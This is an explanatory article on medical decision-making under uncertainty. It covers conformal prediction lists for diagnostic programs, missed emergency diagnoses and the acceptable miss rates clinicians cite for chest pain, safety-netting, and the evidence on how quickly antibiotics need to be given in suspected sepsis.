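A program can list the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients and still miss every patient with a severe disease. This can easily happen by accident, because programs tend to give rare diseases low probabilities. If 10 of 1,000 patients have the severe disease, they also have little influence on the probability cut-off for listing a diagnosis, since the 95% target allows 50 misses.

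*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports a milder version in photographs of seven skin conditions. The lists met their overall target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) reports a test on 15 datasets with a 90% target, in which the lists included the rarer class in an average of only 30.5% of the cases that belonged to it. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports coverage as low as 4.2% for the rare class in data on drug candidates, also with a 90% target.

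The usual remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, using only past patients who had that diagnosis. Each disease then has its own 95% guarantee. In the test on 15 datasets, this raised average coverage of the rarer class to 92.2%.

Setting a separate cut-off for each disease requires many more patients. A 95% guarantee for meningitis requires at least 19 past patients with meningitis, because with fewer the formula puts the disease on everyone's list. If 1% of patients have meningitis, a hospital needs records of about 1,900 patients to find 19. A 99% guarantee requires 99 cases, or about 9,900 patients. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with that much data might do better to use it to improve the program.

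Lists also get longer, because a program that is bad at recognising meningitis has to list it for many people who don't have it. In the loss table for the patient with the stiff neck, the worst-case rule gives antibiotics whenever meningitis is on the list. A 95% guarantee for meningitis then means that 95% of patients with meningitis will get antibiotics, but it doesn't limit how many other people get them. The cut-off for listing meningitis is now also a treatment threshold, set by a target for missed cases instead of by B and H. If 95% coverage required listing meningitis at a probability of 0.5%, the doctor would treat far below the 4.3% threshold.

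Separate cut-offs have another advantage, which is that the guarantee for each diagnosis still holds when a program moves to a new place, as long as patients with each disease look the same in both places. Overall coverage can change because it depends on how common each disease is. Suppose the lists contain the true diagnosis for 97% of patients with a viral illness and 50% of those with meningitis. In a general practice where 1% of patients have meningitis and the rest have a viral illness, overall coverage is 96.5%. In a hospital group like McGill and colleagues', where 9% had meningitis, the same program's coverage falls to 92.8%.

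If the patients or the equipment also differ, neither kind of guarantee holds. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a program to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and tested it on images from two others. Coverage fell below the target until they reset the cut-off with 1,000 images from the new clinics.

### The patients sent home

An overall guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the patients whom the program sends home. With 95% overall coverage, a program would be wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients. If it sent 300 of them home, 45 of the 50 errors could be in that group, so it would have falsely reassured 15% of the patients it sent home.

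*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a version with a separate guarantee for each action. Among the patients for whom the program chooses no action, the list contains the true condition at least 95% of the time, and the same holds for each of the other actions. This is hard because changing a patient's list can change the chosen action, which changes which patients each guarantee covers. The method sets a separate cut-off for each action and adjusts the cut-offs together.

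On the chest X-rays, with α at 5%, the new method was the only one tested that met the target for every action. It made fewer critical errors than the earlier method, but its guaranteed utility was slightly lower. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients, and the other methods never did. The average list grew from 3.25 to 3.37 conditions.

With only four conditions to choose from, a list of more than three gives a radiologist very little information. Kiyani and colleagues' method can produce long lists because adding conditions carries no penalty once it has selected more tests. The lists help in choosing an action, but they are not meant to be a differential diagnosis.

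A guarantee for each action still doesn't protect patients with a rare disease. The table below again assumes 1,000 patients, 10 of them with meningitis, and an α of 5%.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Could all 10 patients with meningitis go home? |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Missing diagnoses among all 1,000 patients | Yes |
| For each action | Missing diagnoses among the patients sent home | Yes, if at least 200 patients go home |
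| For each diagnosis | Missing diagnoses among patients with meningitis | No, about 1 in 20 at most on average |

A patient who has just been sent home would care most about the guarantee for each action, because it describes patients who were sent home. A hospital that wants to catch nearly all of its meningitis cases needs the guarantee for each diagnosis.

### Limiting harmful actions directly

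Even a list that contains the true diagnosis can lead to the wrong action, for example if the loss table assigns too small a loss to a missed melanoma. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) therefore measure how often severely ill patients receive an action that clinicians have marked in advance as harmful, such as routine follow-up for melanoma. Their method extends Wang and Dobriban's with a penalty for lists that would lead to a harmful action. The penalty grows with the program's estimated probability that the patient is severely ill.

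On the chest X-rays, the method reduced the share of ill patients who received no action from 4.68% to 0.54%. The average loss rose from 0.39 to 1.18, compared with 2.94 for always choosing the safe action, so the extra caution made decisions worse overall by the loss table's standard. A hospital that still prefers the more cautious method is in effect judging that its table gives too little weight to missed disease. When Li and Yu added the option of referring a patient to a specialist and assigned it a very low loss, the program referred everyone.

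The study also checked whether the data could support a claim of safety. The skin images set aside for this check included only 42 squamous-cell carcinomas, a type of skin cancer, and the program made no harmful choices among them. However, a program that makes harmful choices in 6.9% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of making none in 42. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 cases without a harmful choice, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

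Li and Yu needed more cases because they compared many versions of the program, and one of them might do well by luck. After allowing for this, they could say only that the error rate for squamous-cell carcinoma was below 21.6%. For the chest X-rays, claiming an error rate under 1% would have required at least 1,233 severe cases, and they had 366. They could support a claim of under 5% for severe cases overall in both the chest and the skin data, but not for squamous-cell carcinoma alone. Their method reports this lack of evidence, which the good overall figure would otherwise hide.

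### What people do with a list

The theory assumes that whoever receives the list will choose the action with the least bad worst outcome. Hullman and colleagues point out that this is only one of several strategies, because the list doesn't show which of its diagnoses are more likely.

Suppose the list for the patient with the stiff neck is "viral illness, meningitis". A doctor who treats the listed diagnoses as equally likely would put meningitis at 50%. Another doctor might have started with 92% for viral illness, 4% for meningitis and 4% for haemorrhage. If this doctor spreads 95% of the probability over the two listed diagnoses in their original proportions, meningitis stays at about 4%. The worst-case rule doesn't use these probabilities, so both doctors would give antibiotics under it.

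Doctors may also read too much into the 95%. It describes the lists as a group, but Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers present it as a personalised measure of uncertainty. The doctor may have information that the program lacks, such as how suddenly the headache began. The guarantee does not account for this, and coverage could be much lower than 95% for patients whose headache came on in seconds.

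In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using lists to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky and to identify patients who should stay in hospital. Both uses depend on whether a particular dangerous condition is on the list. A clinician who is reassured by its absence is relying on coverage for that diagnosis, which an ordinary conformal list does not guarantee.

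Lists of possible answers can help people label things correctly. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment with 450 paid participants on three labelling tasks. People who saw conformal lists were more accurate than people who saw lists of a fixed length, although both kinds contained the right answer equally often. This is probably because the conformal lists were shorter on average and their length showed how uncertain the program was. The experiment measured accuracy, so it counted harmless and dangerous mistakes equally.

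How much harm a longer list does depends on who reads it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who checks the list for the right answer and a person who guesses at random from it. Adding a rare disease to the list helps the expert find it, but makes the guesser less likely to pick the right answer for patients who don't have that disease. A tired doctor on a night shift may be somewhere between the two.

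*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared three conformal methods with the labels that several experts gave the same images of cervical cells. The lists these methods produced reliably contained the true class, but they often included classes that the experts considered unlikely. If a clinician follows the worst-case rule, one such addition can change the treatment.

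## False reassurance: what missed emergencies cost and what miss rate clinicians accept

Doctors act on improbable diagnoses to avoid false reassurance, so how readily they should do so depends on how often patients go home with a dangerous disease and what happens to them next. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022), a review of 279 studies for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, provides the best-known estimates for the United States. It estimated that emergency departments misdiagnose 5.7% of patients, that about 2.0% of all patients come to preventable harm as a result, and that about 0.3% die or suffer permanent disability. With 130 million visits a year, that would mean 7.4 million misdiagnoses and 371,000 cases of death or permanent disability, including about 250,000 deaths.

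Three groups of conditions (stroke, heart attack, and aneurysms or tears of the aorta) cause 28% of the serious harm, and fifteen cause 68%. Meningitis and encephalitis (an infection of the brain itself) tie with sepsis for sixth place. Newman-Toker and colleagues took these shares from malpractice claims, which may overcount mistakes that are easy to prove later from an old X-ray. Even so, the short list somewhat supports teaching doctors a handful of diagnoses to exclude for each complaint.

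### Three small studies and 250,000 deaths

Most of the 279 studies covered a single disease. The overall rates depend on three small studies from outside the United States.

| Place | Patients | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenerife, Spain | 500 who went home, half of whom came back within 72 hours | A later diagnosis that differed from the first | 20% of those who came back, 4% of the others |
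| Bern, Switzerland | 755 admitted to hospital | An important difference between the emergency and final hospital diagnoses | 12% |
| Ottawa, Canada | 503 from the high-acuity areas of two departments | Preventable harm from a diagnostic error within two weeks | 2.0% (10 patients, one of whom died) |

Few patients in Tenerife came back within 72 hours, so the error rate for everyone who went home was close to 4%. Newman-Toker and colleagues averaged the Spanish and Swiss results to get 5.7%. The 2.0% harm rate and the 0.2% death rate both came from the Canadian study, and the death rate was based on a single death. The patient who died had chest pain and a blood test that suggested heart damage, so the emergency doctors called in cardiology, but the cause was a tear in the aorta.

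Emergency physicians objected strongly to the AHRQ report. In the *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022), the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and eight other bodies pointed out that Spain and Switzerland had no residency training in emergency medicine at the time. ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023) added that trainees or doctors from other specialties saw nearly 90% of the patients in Tenerife, and that only 2% of patients had a CT scan. It also argued that a changed diagnosis is not always an error, and that only a full review of the case can show whether it was.

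One death among 503 patients is also consistent with a wide range of true rates. ACEP Now calculated that the ordinary 95% confidence interval would run from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. Newman-Toker and colleagues considered that interval implausibly wide and replaced it with a "plausible range" of half to twice their estimate. According to ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy*, a member of the review's own expert panel had called the national extrapolation a "fatal flaw" and asked for it to be removed.

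Freeman's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* reports the reviewers' reply that they had checked the 0.2% against other evidence. About 3% of patients die within 30 days of an emergency visit, so a rate of 0.2% would mean that misdiagnosis caused 6.7% of those deaths. Autopsy studies give 5 to 13%. The reviewers also compared the rate with the 0.12% of Medicare patients over 65 who die within a week of going home from an emergency department with a diagnosis that should not have been fatal. But that figure includes deaths from every cause, and the autopsy studies cover hospital deaths in general. These checks show that 0.2% is possible, but they do not narrow the range much.

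Studies that look only at hospital records err in the other direction, by undercounting harm. Newman-Toker and colleagues pooled such studies and found an average harm rate of 0.022%, about a ninetieth of the Canadian figure. These studies mostly counted patients who returned to the same hospital within days, although more than a third of misdiagnosed patients may go to a different one. The Canadian researchers tried both methods at the same two departments and found harm in 2.0% of patients by following them up, but in only 0.11% by searching records. The national number of deaths is still uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

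Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, used Medicare claims rather than extrapolating from other countries. In 4.5% of 302,837 emergency admissions of people aged 65 and over for ten dangerous conditions, the patient had gone home from an emergency department in the previous nine days. Some of those visits would have been for something unrelated, so they subtracted the rate of such visits among similar people on random dates, 1.2%, which left about 3.2%.

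The rate was 2.1% for bleeding in the brain, but 10.9% for meningitis or encephalitis and 15.6% for a spinal abscess. So roughly one in nine older people admitted to hospital with meningitis or encephalitis, the kind of infection feared in the patient with the stiff neck, had probably been sent home shortly before.

Patients with an earlier visit were slightly more likely to die within 30 days (15.7% against 14.9%), but among patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, those with an earlier visit were less likely to die (25.3% against 36.3%). Lin and colleagues think doctors miss milder bleeds more easily, and they cite studies in which missed patients did worse than others whose bleeds were equally mild. Their study also leaves out anyone who died before returning to hospital, so the small overall difference does not prove that missed diagnoses do little harm.

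### Missed heart attacks, counted three ways

Doctors have argued more about the acceptable miss rate for chest pain than for any other complaint. Studies usually measure major adverse cardiac events within 30 days, meaning deaths, heart attacks, or procedures to reopen or bypass a heart artery.

Doctors often learn that emergency departments miss 2% of heart attacks. First10EM's *Stress Tests Part 1* traces the number to a study of 10,689 patients with suspected heart trouble, 19 of whom went home with a heart attack. Those 19 were about 2% of the patients who had a heart attack, but under 0.2% of all the patients. A third figure, the rate among the patients who went home, matters most when a doctor is about to discharge someone. Suppose 1,000 people arrive with chest pain, 100 of them have a cardiac event, and the department sends 400 home, including 2 of the 100:

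| Missed events as a share of | Rate |
|---|---|
| All patients with chest pain | 2 in 1,000, or 0.2% |
| Patients who have a cardiac event | 2 in 100, or 2% |
| Patients who went home | 2 in 400, or 0.5% |

The definition of an event matters as much. In *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score*, 2.2% of the patients whom doctors discharged had an event under a broad definition that included planned procedures. The rate was 0.5% under a definition that included only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures.

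### What rate clinicians accept

Than, Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *What is an acceptable risk of major adverse cardiac event*, asked clinicians what risk they would accept in patients leaving the emergency department with chest pain, a question later researchers reused. The American College of Emergency Physicians' 2018 guideline said that most patients and providers would accept a 30-day miss rate of 1 to 2%. ACEP Now's *How to Manage Suspected Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2018) explains that most emergency physicians aim for under 1%. The guideline committee considered 2% more realistic, because at that level it is doubtful that more testing does more good than harm. The 2% figure is close to the 1.8% that Kline's team calculated for clots in the lung.

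Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, asked attendees at a 2018 emergency medicine conference, shortly before the guideline came out, what miss rate they would accept. Of 509 respondents, 47% would accept only 0.01 to 0.1%, and 29% would accept 1 to 2%. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What Is the Acceptable Miss Rate for a Major Adverse Cardiac Event*, repeated the survey at the 2021 conference, where 50% chose the lowest rates and 31% chose 1 to 2%. Samuels and colleagues describe both results as similar to Than's. The guideline seems to have changed few minds, though only 126 of 2,187 attendees answered the second survey.

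If we treat the miss rate a clinician accepts as the risk threshold for admitting a single patient, it implies how many unnecessary admissions are as bad as one missed event. At a threshold of 1%, that number is 99.

| Highest acceptable risk | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|
| 2% | 49 to 1 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 to 1 |

The ratios are even more extreme for preventable events alone. If admission would prevent only one in five events, a threshold of 0.1% means accepting almost 5,000 unnecessary admissions to prevent one. The survey question did not mention any downside of caution, which makes it easy to give a very low answer.

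### The average patient and the borderline patient

These ratios assume that clinicians were giving a threshold. But a miss rate is an average over everyone who goes home, while a threshold applies to the patient whom the doctor is only just willing to send home. Here is an invented department that discharges patients with a risk of up to 2%:

| Risk of a cardiac event | Patients who go home | Expected events |
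|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 0.6 |
| 0.5% | 300 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.1 |

The miss rate is 0.41%. Mistaking that for the threshold would give a cost ratio of 243 to 1, when the department is using 49 to 1. If the department sent home another 1,000 patients with a 0.1% risk, the miss rate would fall to about 0.26%, even though the doctors would be making decisions the same way.

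The survey question did not make clear whether it was asking for an average miss rate or a risk threshold for individual patients. It referred to discharging "a patient", which suggests a threshold, but the answers were rates of missed events. A clinician who answered 0.1% and meant an average may have a threshold several times higher. The guideline's 1 to 2% is also an average, so a department that met it exactly would send some people home with a risk well above 2%.

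*The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a Dutch survey, found that general practitioners wanted to miss only 0.1 to 1.0% of cases and to make no more than 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals. If they meant 25 to 50 for each emergency they caught, their threshold for referral would be a 2 to 4% chance of an emergency. A 2% threshold is compatible with a miss rate below 1%, because the risk among patients who aren't referred can easily average less than half the threshold.

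Many emergency departments estimate a patient's risk of a major adverse cardiac event with the HEART score, which gives 0 to 2 points each for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0 to 3 is low risk, but the risk varies within that group. In *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event Risk With a HEART Score of 3*, Janese, Byun-Andersen and colleagues (2025) reported a raised risk among patients who scored 3 at one urban hospital.

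Doctors seem to notice some differences in risk among patients with low HEART scores. Wang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)*, studied 33,392 low-scoring patients at six US emergency departments. Doctors sent home 31,291 of them, and 0.26% of these had a cardiac event within 30 days. They admitted the other 2,101, and 1.90% of these had an event. Most of the events in the admitted group were procedures on heart arteries, which are more likely once a patient is in hospital having tests. But deaths were also more common among admitted patients, at 0.48% against 0.06%, so the doctors had probably identified patients at higher risk.

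### The HEART Pathway trial

The HEART Pathway combines the score with two troponin tests three hours apart. If the score is 3 or less and both tests are normal, it recommends discharge without a stress test or a scan of the heart arteries. Researchers at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center in North Carolina tested it in a randomised trial of 282 patients between 2012 and 2014.

| | HEART Pathway | Usual care |
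|---|---|---|
| Left early, without stress testing or artery imaging | 39.7% | 18.4% |
| Had such a test within 30 days | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Median stay | 9.9 hours | 21.9 hours |
| Missed cardiac events | 0 | 0 |

All 17 patients who had a cardiac event had it during the first visit, and none of them was in the pathway's low-risk group. Doctors overruled the pathway for 19 of its 66 low-risk patients and kept them for further testing. Two low-risk patients had an abnormal stress test. One then had a catheter examination that found no coronary disease, and the other's cardiologist presumed the result was a false positive.

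The trial gives good evidence that the pathway shortens stays, but it was too small to show that the pathway is safe. None of the 66 low-risk patients had an event, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 patients without a single event, so no trial of this size could satisfy doctors who demand that much certainty. Wang and colleagues followed a much larger group, which is more informative, although they may have missed events treated at hospitals that did not share records.

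### Why clinicians want more certainty

Part of the explanation is legal. Weinstock and colleagues note that missed heart attacks lead to more US malpractice claims than any other condition, and Samuels and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of physicians think doctors order more tests because they fear being sued. *Medical Malpractice and Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Emergency Departments* found a diagnostic error in 68.5% of 108 lawsuits. The first diagnosis was often something ordinary, such as a cold or a simple headache.

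Patients may sue over a missed heart attack but rarely over an infection caught during an unnecessary admission. In the threshold formula, the doctor's own expected loss from a miss adds to B. If the doctor of the patient with the stiff neck counts the risk of a lawsuit as another 45, B doubles and the threshold falls from 4.3% to 2.2%. More people without meningitis then get antibiotics for the doctor's benefit. The size of this effect is unclear. Weinstock and colleagues report that doctors' handling of chest pain varies with their comfort with risk, but not necessarily with whether a patient has sued them.

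Regret pushes in the same direction. A doctor may hear about the patient who went home and had a heart attack, but will almost never learn which admitted patients would have been fine at home. Fujii and Osaki's result, that sensitivity to regret lowers the threshold when B is larger than H, fits chest pain well.

Clinicians also overestimate how likely disease is. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan and colleagues (2021) gave 553 US practitioners short patient cases. In the case about poor blood supply to the heart, the typical estimate was 10%, but the evidence supported 1 to 4.4%. After a positive stress test, the typical estimate rose to 70%, but the correct range was 2 to 11%. A doctor who sets a threshold of 1% but whose estimates are three times too high is really acting at a true probability of 0.33%. Overestimation can't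 explain the low answers in the conference surveys, since the respondents picked a probability directly, but it may make their practice even more cautious than their answers.

The emergency physician Jerry Jones defended the caution in a comment on the ACEP Now article about the guideline. He wrote that doctors should aim for zero missed events, because aiming for 2% will produce more than 2%. He also thought it unethical to talk patients into a risk that he would not accept himself. But patients may weigh the risk differently. A First10EM post predicts that most would choose to go home if told their chance of a heart attack in the coming weeks to months was 1 to 3 in 1,000.

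### The argument over "what if"

In BMJ Group's *What if*, an emergency doctor in the UK argues that the phrase "what if" is damaging emergency medicine. Doctors ask, for example, "What if the headache is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, or the chest pain a tear in the aorta?" The doctor attributes the phrase, and many decisions, to fear of missing something rare and of the complaints, lawsuits and disciplinary action that could follow.

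The case against admitting patients as a precaution is strongest when their tests are normal. Weinstock and colleagues describe 7,266 patients admitted with chest pain despite reassuring vital signs, ECGs and two troponin tests. Four of them, or about 1 in 1,800, had a serious cardiac event in hospital. Admission can also cause harm, including infections, falls, clots and confusion in older patients. Weinstock and colleagues cite an estimate that preventable harm contributes to the death of 1 in 164 hospital patients.

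That estimate covers people much sicker than someone staying overnight with chest pain. But if the risk for low-risk patients were only a tenth as high, admitting 10,000 of them would contribute to about 6 deaths. In Wang and colleagues' study, roughly the same number died of any cause within 30 days among every 10,000 patients sent home. Admission would have to prevent nearly all of those deaths to offset the deaths it contributed to.

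More testing doesn't reliably catch more disease. Lin and colleagues cite a programme to find spinal abscesses earlier that increased testing but did not improve accuracy.

But doctors still often miss some diseases. Excessive worry can hardly explain a miss rate of more than 10% for meningitis among older patients, and Newman-Toker and colleagues found average rates of missed stroke as high as 40% when dizziness was the main symptom. The admissions in Wang and colleagues' study also suggest that a doctor's unease provides information that a score leaves out.

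Much of the disagreement disappears if a clinician worried about a bleed first asks a simple question, such as whether the headache came on in seconds, and orders a scan only if the answer makes a bleed likely enough.

### Safety-netting

Doctors can also reduce the harm from a missed emergency by telling patients when to come back, which is called safety-netting. This lowers B, as it did for the patient with the stiff neck, and so raises the threshold.

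Suppose a doctor's threshold for admitting someone with chest pain is 1%, which means that B is 99 times H. If clear instructions bring half of the patients sent home with a developing heart attack back in time for treatment to achieve 80% of its benefit, the instructions recover 40% of B. The threshold then rises to about 1.7%, and the doctor can safely send more people home because some mistakes can be reversed.

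The first week after discharge matters most. Newman-Toker and colleagues describe a Danish hospital where 1.6% of discharged patients came back within 30 days because of a diagnostic error, nearly all of them within seven days. Instructions to come back work less well when the disease gives no warning. *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management* followed 12,853 emergency visits for chest pain that ended in discharge after a short observation. Cardiac events occurred within 30 days after 25 of these visits, and four of the events were cardiac arrests outside hospital.

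The same study gives an idea of the burden of safety-netting. Patients came back with chest pain within 72 hours in 277 cases, about eleven times the number of cardiac events in the whole month. Some would have returned without any instructions, and each return visit is a much smaller burden than an admission.

Good instructions for the patient with the stiff neck would be to return at once, day or night, for drowsiness, confusion or a worsening headache. Someone else at home should hear them too, because patients may not notice their own confusion. If the patient lives alone, the doctor can count on much less benefit from the instructions, and the threshold for antibiotics should stay closer to 4.3%.

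How doctors word a diagnosis also matters. "It's only a virus" discourages a patient from coming back, while "it's probably a virus, but we haven't ruled out meningitis" gives the same diagnosis and keeps the patient alert to changes. *ED Protocols Might Add to Liability Exposure of Low-risk Chest Pain* advises doctors to record what they told the patient about which conditions the tests had and had not ruled out. Doctors worried about lawsuits therefore have a reason to have this conversation, which burdens the patient far less than a night in hospital.

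## Over-treatment: antibiotics for suspected sepsis

A doctor worried about chest pain usually admits the patient or orders more tests, but for suspected sepsis, hospital rules and guidelines often call for treatment before the doctor knows whether the patient has the disease. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of the main international guideline, defines sepsis as an infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. It estimates that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, the circulation also fails, and patients may need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

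### Treating before the diagnosis is clear

The early signs of sepsis include fever, a fast pulse and rapid breathing, which are also common in viral infections, heart disease and dehydration. Prescott and colleagues describe a study of 221,429 ambulance records in which a score based on vital signs identified 73% of the patients with sepsis, but only 6.5% of the people it flagged had the disease. No single test can confirm or exclude sepsis. Blood cultures, which show whether bacteria grow from a blood sample, are positive in only 10 to 20% of patients who have it.

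Early treatment can also make the diagnosis harder to confirm. Among 325 patients with suspected sepsis and poor circulation, blood cultures were positive in 31.4% before antibiotics and 19.4% about 70 minutes after the first dose. A negative culture taken after treatment is therefore weaker evidence that the patient was never infected, which gives the doctor less reason to stop the drugs. The guideline recommends taking blood first, if this doesn't delay treatment.

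Regulators began setting time limits for antibiotics in sepsis in the 2010s. Since 2013, New York State has required hospitals to follow sepsis protocols that include giving broad-spectrum antibiotics, which work against many kinds of bacteria, within three hours. In 2015 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the largest US public insurance programmes, introduced a hospital quality measure called SEP-1. According to *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis* (Rhee, Chen and colleagues, 2024), it requires broad-spectrum antibiotics within three hours of the onset of sepsis. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, run by two intensive-care societies, set a goal of one hour in 2018. Its 2021 guideline set different limits for different patients, and the 2026 edition kept them.

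### How much harm an hour's delay does

*Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) is one of the largest studies of treatment timing. It analysed 49,331 patients treated under the New York rules at 149 hospitals, 22.8% of whom died in hospital. Each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death. Patients who received blood cultures, a blood lactate test and antibiotics within the first hour had a death rate about 3 percentage points lower than those who waited six hours for all three. The association seemed stronger in patients on vasopressors.

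*The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis* (Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues, 2017) covers 35,000 emergency patients, grouped by severity. An hour's delay in giving antibiotics added 1.8 percentage points to the death rate in septic shock, 0.4 points in severe sepsis (the older term for sepsis with organ failure) and 0.3 points in milder cases.

Smaller studies are less consistent. In *Time-to-antibiotics and clinical outcomes in patients with sepsis and septic shock*, which followed 3,035 patients, those in shock had 34% lower odds of death if they received antibiotics within an hour. Patients without shock had 15% lower odds, but that difference could be due to chance. *Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control* reports more deaths after delay in patients with and without shock, while *Antimicrobials administration time in patients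 with suspected sepsis* reports no effect of delay among 2,215 patients, including those in shock.

All of these studies are observational, so doctors decided who got antibiotics quickly. They tend to treat the sickest patients first, which can make early treatment look dangerous. In *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments*, a study of 24 Norwegian hospitals, 13.6% of patients who had antibiotics within an hour died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those who had them after two to three hours. In a Japanese study, *Implementation of earlier antibiotic administration in patients with severe sepsis*, 28.0% of patients given antibiotics in the first hour died, compared with 20.2% of those given them in the second. Adjusting for severity barely changed the gap. Prompt antibiotics are very unlikely to have caused the extra deaths, so the adjustment probably didn't fully account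 for how ill the patients were.

Bias can also make early antibiotics look more beneficial than they are. Patients with vague symptoms wait longer for treatment and may do worse for other reasons, and a department that is slow with antibiotics may be slow with everything else. Seymour and colleagues found that each hour's delay in taking a blood culture was also associated with 4% higher odds of death, although a blood culture is not a treatment. Staff usually take the culture and give the antibiotic at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the antibiotic from the effect of quick care in general.

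Seymour and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain their result only if it were at least twice as common in patients treated an hour later and raised the odds of death by more than 35%. That would be a large factor to miss after adjusting for age, other illnesses, shock and lactate (which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). But the Japanese result suggests that such adjustments can leave a lot unaccounted for.

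### The ambulance trial

A randomised trial avoids these biases because it assigns early treatment at random. Alam, Oskam and colleagues (2017), in *Prehospital antibiotics in the ambulance for sepsis*, ran the first such trial, PHANTASi, with ten Dutch ambulance services. They trained ambulance staff to recognise sepsis, then assigned 2,698 patients with a suspected infection and an abnormal temperature to usual care or to an intravenous antibiotic in the ambulance. The ambulance group received antibiotics a median of 26 minutes before reaching hospital, and the usual-care group received them 70 minutes after arrival, 96 minutes later.

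After 28 days, 8% of each group had died. Fewer patients in the ambulance group had to return to hospital (7% against 10%), which the researchers could not explain. They advised against giving antibiotics in ambulances for suspected sepsis.

The trial is good evidence that giving antibiotics 96 minutes earlier makes no large difference to patients like these, but it cannot exclude a small one. If the New York estimate of 4% per hour applied to them, the earlier treatment would lower the death rate by about half a percentage point. The death rate in the ambulance group was 0.4 points lower, with a confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The result is therefore as consistent with the New York estimate as with no effect. Alam and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall of 6 points because they expected about 40% of patients to die. Reliably detecting a difference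 of half a point would take about 90,000 patients.

The trial also shows little about septic shock because only 3 to 4% of its patients had it, compared with 45% in the New York study. Among those in shock, 19 of 66 died in the ambulance group and 10 of 37 in the usual-care group, and these numbers are too small to compare.

The randomisation also partly failed. Some ambulance staff were so eager to give antibiotics that they opened sealed envelopes until they found one that assigned the patient to receive them. The ambulance group had 398 more patients than the other, although the groups were similar in age and severity. An analysis of about 800 patients from two regions where the groups were closer in size gave the same result.

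Prescott and colleagues describe a second trial, of 872 emergency patients, in which a one-hour treatment protocol brought antibiotics forward by 73 minutes. The death rate was 19% lower in relative terms, but the confidence interval ran from 52% lower to 39% higher. They doubt that anyone could run a trial large enough to settle the question. In *Prehospital antibiotics and intravenous fluids for patients with sepsis*, Scales, Rogowsky and colleagues (2025) have published the plan for another randomised trial in ambulances, which tests antibiotics and fluids separately.

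### Patients who did not need the drugs

Almost everyone in the New York study had sepsis, so it can help estimate B, the benefit of early treatment, but not H, the harm to patients who turn out to have something else. To estimate H, researchers have to start with everyone doctors treated for suspected sepsis.

*Likelihood of Bacterial Infection in Patients Treated with Broad-Spectrum Intravenous Antibiotics* (2021) did this at four Massachusetts emergency departments.

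Reviewers read the records of a random sample of 300 adults who had blood cultures and broad-spectrum antibiotics, and judged how likely it was that each had a bacterial infection. Infection was definite in 38%, likely in 27%, unlikely in 18% and definitely absent in 16%. The most common final diagnosis in the last two groups was a viral infection (28%), followed by heart disease or excess fluid (9%) and the effects of drugs (9%). The proportions were similar among patients who went straight to intensive care, so the diagnosis was not much clearer even in severe illness. Patients who definitely had no bacterial infection received antibiotics for a median of three days.

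*Frequency of Antibiotic Overtreatment and Associated Harms* (Shappell, Yu and Klompas, 2025) reviewed 600 adults treated for suspected sepsis at seven hospitals between 2019 and 2022.

| Finding | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Definite or probable bacterial infection | 411 of 600 | 68.5% |
| Infection less likely or definitely absent | 189 of 600 | 31.5% |
| Infected, but given broader drugs than necessary | 325 of 411 | 79.1% |
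| Possible antibiotic complication within 90 days | 104 of 600 | 17.3% |

The most common complication, in 8% of patients, was a new infection with bacteria resistant to the usual drugs, or new carriage of such bacteria without illness. Everyone in the study received antibiotics, so the study cannot show how many of these complications would have happened without them.

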